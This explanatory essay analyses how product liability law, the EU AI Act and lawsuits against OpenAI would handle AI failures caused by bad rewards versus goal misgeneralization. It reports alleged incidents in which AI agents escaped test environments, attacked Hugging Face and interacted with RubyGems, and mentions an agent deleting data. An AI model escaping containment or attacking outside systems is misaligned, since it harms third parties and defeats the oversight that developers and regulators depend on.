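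The design test is closer to the engineers' causal question because it depends on whether a different design would have reduced the risk. But a claimant does not need to find the main cause. In the bug-fixing example, either correcting the labels or keeping the agent away from harder bugs would have prevented the deletions, so a claimant could use either as the alternative design if it was reasonable.

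These categories may matter in Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI over ChatGPT, filed on 1 June 2026. PPC Land (2026) reports that the claims include negligence, which requires proof of carelessness, and strict liability, which does not. The Florida Attorney General also wants to hold OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, personally liable for conduct that the complaint calls reckless. That accusation is about what Altman knew and did, so diagnosing the model would not settle it.

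### Europe's new product liability rules

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) makes manufacturers liable for defective products without proof of fault. It covers software and applies to products that reach the market or enter service after 8 December 2026. Member states must write it into national law by 9 December, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*.

Under the directive, a product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect or than the law requires. Researchers use a different standard, the designers' intended goal, to separate the two failures. A system could do exactly what its designers wanted and still be defective because people are entitled to expect something safer. It could also miss its designers' goal, as the CoinRun agent did, without being unsafe.

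Under the directive's introductory recitals, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour "should remain liable for behaviour that causes harm". Recitals are not binding, but courts use them to interpret a law. The binding text requires courts to take account of a product's ability to keep learning. Together, these provisions close much of Matthias's gap where compensation is concerned.

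Foreseeability still matters because courts must consider how people could reasonably be expected to use a product, including some misuse. A manufacturer can also escape liability by proving that no one could have discovered the defect with existing scientific and technical knowledge. If the manufacturer can still update the product, knowledge gained after the sale also counts.

Research on AI failures could make this defence harder to use. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues, 2024) catalogues known sources of risk in general-purpose AI and argues that knowledge of them belongs to the state of the art. A developer today could hardly argue that nobody knew a model might learn the wrong goal from correct rewards. But the defence concerns the particular defect, and a developer who knew that goal misgeneralization exists may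 still have been unable to find a particular instance of it.

Under the directive, an injured person also wouldn't have to establish whether the reward or the inductive bias was to blame. Once a claim is plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, which could include training records. If the company refuses, the court presumes that the product is defective. If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant only has to show that a defect, or its link to the harm, is likely, and the court then presumes it. The company can try to rebut either presumption.

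The distinction matters more for suppliers. The maker of a defective component is not liable if it proves that the defect came from the larger product's design or from that product manufacturer's instructions. So a supplier that trained a model exactly as its customer instructed could defend itself by showing that the customer's specification was wrong. The customer would still be liable to the injured person.

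Regardless of the date, none of this would have helped Hugging Face, because the directive compensates only natural persons, not companies, and excludes property used exclusively for professional purposes.

### Intended purpose and robustness in the AI Act

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, imposes duties that correspond to both kinds of failure. Providers of high-risk systems must assess the risks a system poses when it is used for its intended purpose and when it is misused in reasonably foreseeable ways. They must also make it as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings. The same company owes both duties, so it would gain little by proving that an accident was a robustness failure rather than a specification failure.

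The intended purpose depends on what the provider writes in its instructions, advertising and technical documents. A provider could try to reduce its duties by describing that purpose narrowly, but the rule on foreseeable misuse limits this by covering other uses that might result from predictable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems. Organizations that use a high-risk system have their own duties, including following the instructions and monitoring the system's operation.

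These duties do not apply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026) reports that an amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for some systems and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover. Separate rules for general-purpose models are already in force. According to Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, the European Commission has been able to evaluate these models, restrict their sale and fine their providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million since 2 August 2026.

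The Act works through regulators rather than claims by victims, but breaching it can affect a victim's claim under the liability directive. A court applying the directive presumes that a product is defective if it breaks a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred.

### California's case against OpenAI

California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the Hugging Face break-in and other incidents. Smalley (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* that the state accuses the company of unfair business practices and of being a public nuisance. California Attorney General Rob Bonta, in *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), accuses OpenAI of knowingly developing and testing advanced models without the safeguards needed to protect the public.

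Huo (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, reports that Bonta considers the attack "entirely foreseeable" because of OpenAI's poor security practices. According to the complaint, OpenAI knew that its models "do not behave predictably" and deliberately trained and experimented with them without the safeguards it puts in its public models. California argues that this unpredictability is a reason OpenAI should have taken more care, whereas Matthias used unpredictability to argue that manufacturers are not responsible.

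Smalley describes other, more specific allegations about the risk. The state says OpenAI officials told Bonta's office that the company had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. It also says that in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI ignored obvious signs that agents had escaped their test environment. If true, these claims would be stronger evidence than a general warning that AI is unpredictable, because they concern the kind of event that happened next.

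OpenAI has disclosed that the break-in happened, but the claims about what it knew beforehand, whether its safeguards were inadequate and whether it broke the law are still allegations. In *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, Boone (2026) quotes a spokesperson who says the company has published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards, and that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified. The claim that other labs have identified the same problem may help OpenAI show that it was no more careless than its competitors, but it may also make it harder to argue that the danger was unforeseeable.

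Bonta wants a judge to make the company change its practices and give up any profits from those he considers risky. The state is also seeking civil penalties of $2,500 per violation. None of these remedies seems to require deciding whether the agents' habits came from bad rewards or bad generalization. The training records could still matter, because if OpenAI had noticed before July that training was rewarding unauthorized behaviour, that would support the claim that it could have foreseen the attack.

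### Does the AI Act cover a model in testing?

The European Commission is considering a similar question about OpenAI and Anthropic. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described an inquiry into their agents' attacks on outside organizations. According to Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, the companies had already supplied documents voluntarily, but the Commission's AI Office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information. One topic was whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

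Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, relays a Bloomberg report, based on unnamed sources, that formal investigations could open in December 2026 or slip to January. The Commission has confirmed only that it is assessing the companies' replies, so it has not found that either company broke the law in these attacks.

Both companies could rely on the AI Act's exemption for research, testing and development done before a model reaches the market or enters service. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) quotes the legal researcher Gianmarco Gori, who calls the Act "product legislation" and sees no clear consensus on how the AI Office's powers apply to unreleased models. The Commission holds that providers of advanced models must assess and reduce serious risks throughout a model's life, starting with its main training run. In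 Stanciuc's account of the Bloomberg report, these views can be combined by treating the incidents as failures of risk assessment during internal research.

The exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions, which the Act defines as testing a system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulation, to gather data. Anthropic meant its tests to be simulations, but a mistake let them reach the real world. They stay within the exclusion if the developer's intention decides what counts as real-world testing, but probably not if the actual conditions do. The exclusion is for work before release, so it also applies less easily to the Hugging Face attack, where some of the agents ran on a public model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

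Gori raises a similar problem about product liability, where a manufacturer might argue that it lost control of a product against its will. It is unclear whether a company could simply say that it never wanted this to happen, or whether regulators should examine what it did to prevent it. Making responsibility depend on precautions seems more sensible. Almost no company wants its model to attack strangers, so a defence based on wishes alone would excuse nearly every company.

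Soares also reports that the Commission has acknowledged a narrower lapse by OpenAI, which did not submit a required report about an incident in May. In that incident, OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and interacted with RubyGems, a service for sharing software. The duty to report concerns what a company does after an incident, so it doesn't depend on why the models misbehaved.

### A burst pipe

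An invented example shows how the rules might divide responsibility between a developer, a deployer and a user. A developer trains an AI heating controller in simulated flats, each with someone living in it, and sells it. The reward goes down when energy costs rise or when anyone at home is uncomfortable. A housing company installs the controller in a building. In January, a tenant chooses the setting "save as much as possible" and goes away for two weeks.

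The controller turns off the heating. A pipe freezes and bursts. The water ruins €6,000 worth of the tenant's belongings and €14,000 worth of a neighbour's, and damages the housing company's walls.

This is a specification failure under Ngo's scoring test, because the reward gives a high score to leaving an empty flat unheated. But it is a generalization failure under the feedback test, because the reward was right for every flat in training.

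If the new directive applies, the neighbour would have to show that the controller lacked the safety the public is entitled to expect. People often leave home in winter, and ordinary thermostats commonly protect against frost, so this claim looks strong under either diagnosis. The developer would owe the neighbour the full €14,000, even if the tenant or the housing company had also been careless. The tenant's own carelessness could reduce the tenant's compensation, to €4,500 if a court took off a quarter. The walls are purely professional property, so the housing company would have to rely on its contract or on other national law.

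Changing the precautions would affect the result more than changing the diagnosis.

| Facts | Developer | Housing company | Tenant |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | Probably liable for a defective product | Liable under national law if it was careless, for example by ignoring earlier complaints about cold flats | Claim may be smaller because of the chosen setting |
| The manual warned tenants to keep the heating on in winter | Probably still liable, because a warning alone does not make a defective product safe | Possibly careless if it never passed on the manual | Claim may be smaller still if the tenant had read the warning |
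| A simple switch turned the heating on below 5°C, but the housing company disconnected it | Has a good argument that the product was safe, unless it should have expected this | Probably careless, and possibly liable as a manufacturer if this was a substantial modification | Less likely to be at fault, since the tenant could expect the switch to work |

The diagnosis would matter more if the developer had bought the controller's model from an AI laboratory. Suppose the developer supplied the simulated flats and told the laboratory to train a model that saved energy and kept homes safe. The laboratory could say that the instructions were at fault because the simulation left out empty flats. The developer could reply that keeping homes safe plainly included preventing frozen pipes, and that the model had generalized badly. Their contract could settle this by stating which company had to account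 for empty flats. If it did not, a court deciding which company should bear the cost would face the same disagreement as the researchers who tried to classify CoinRun.
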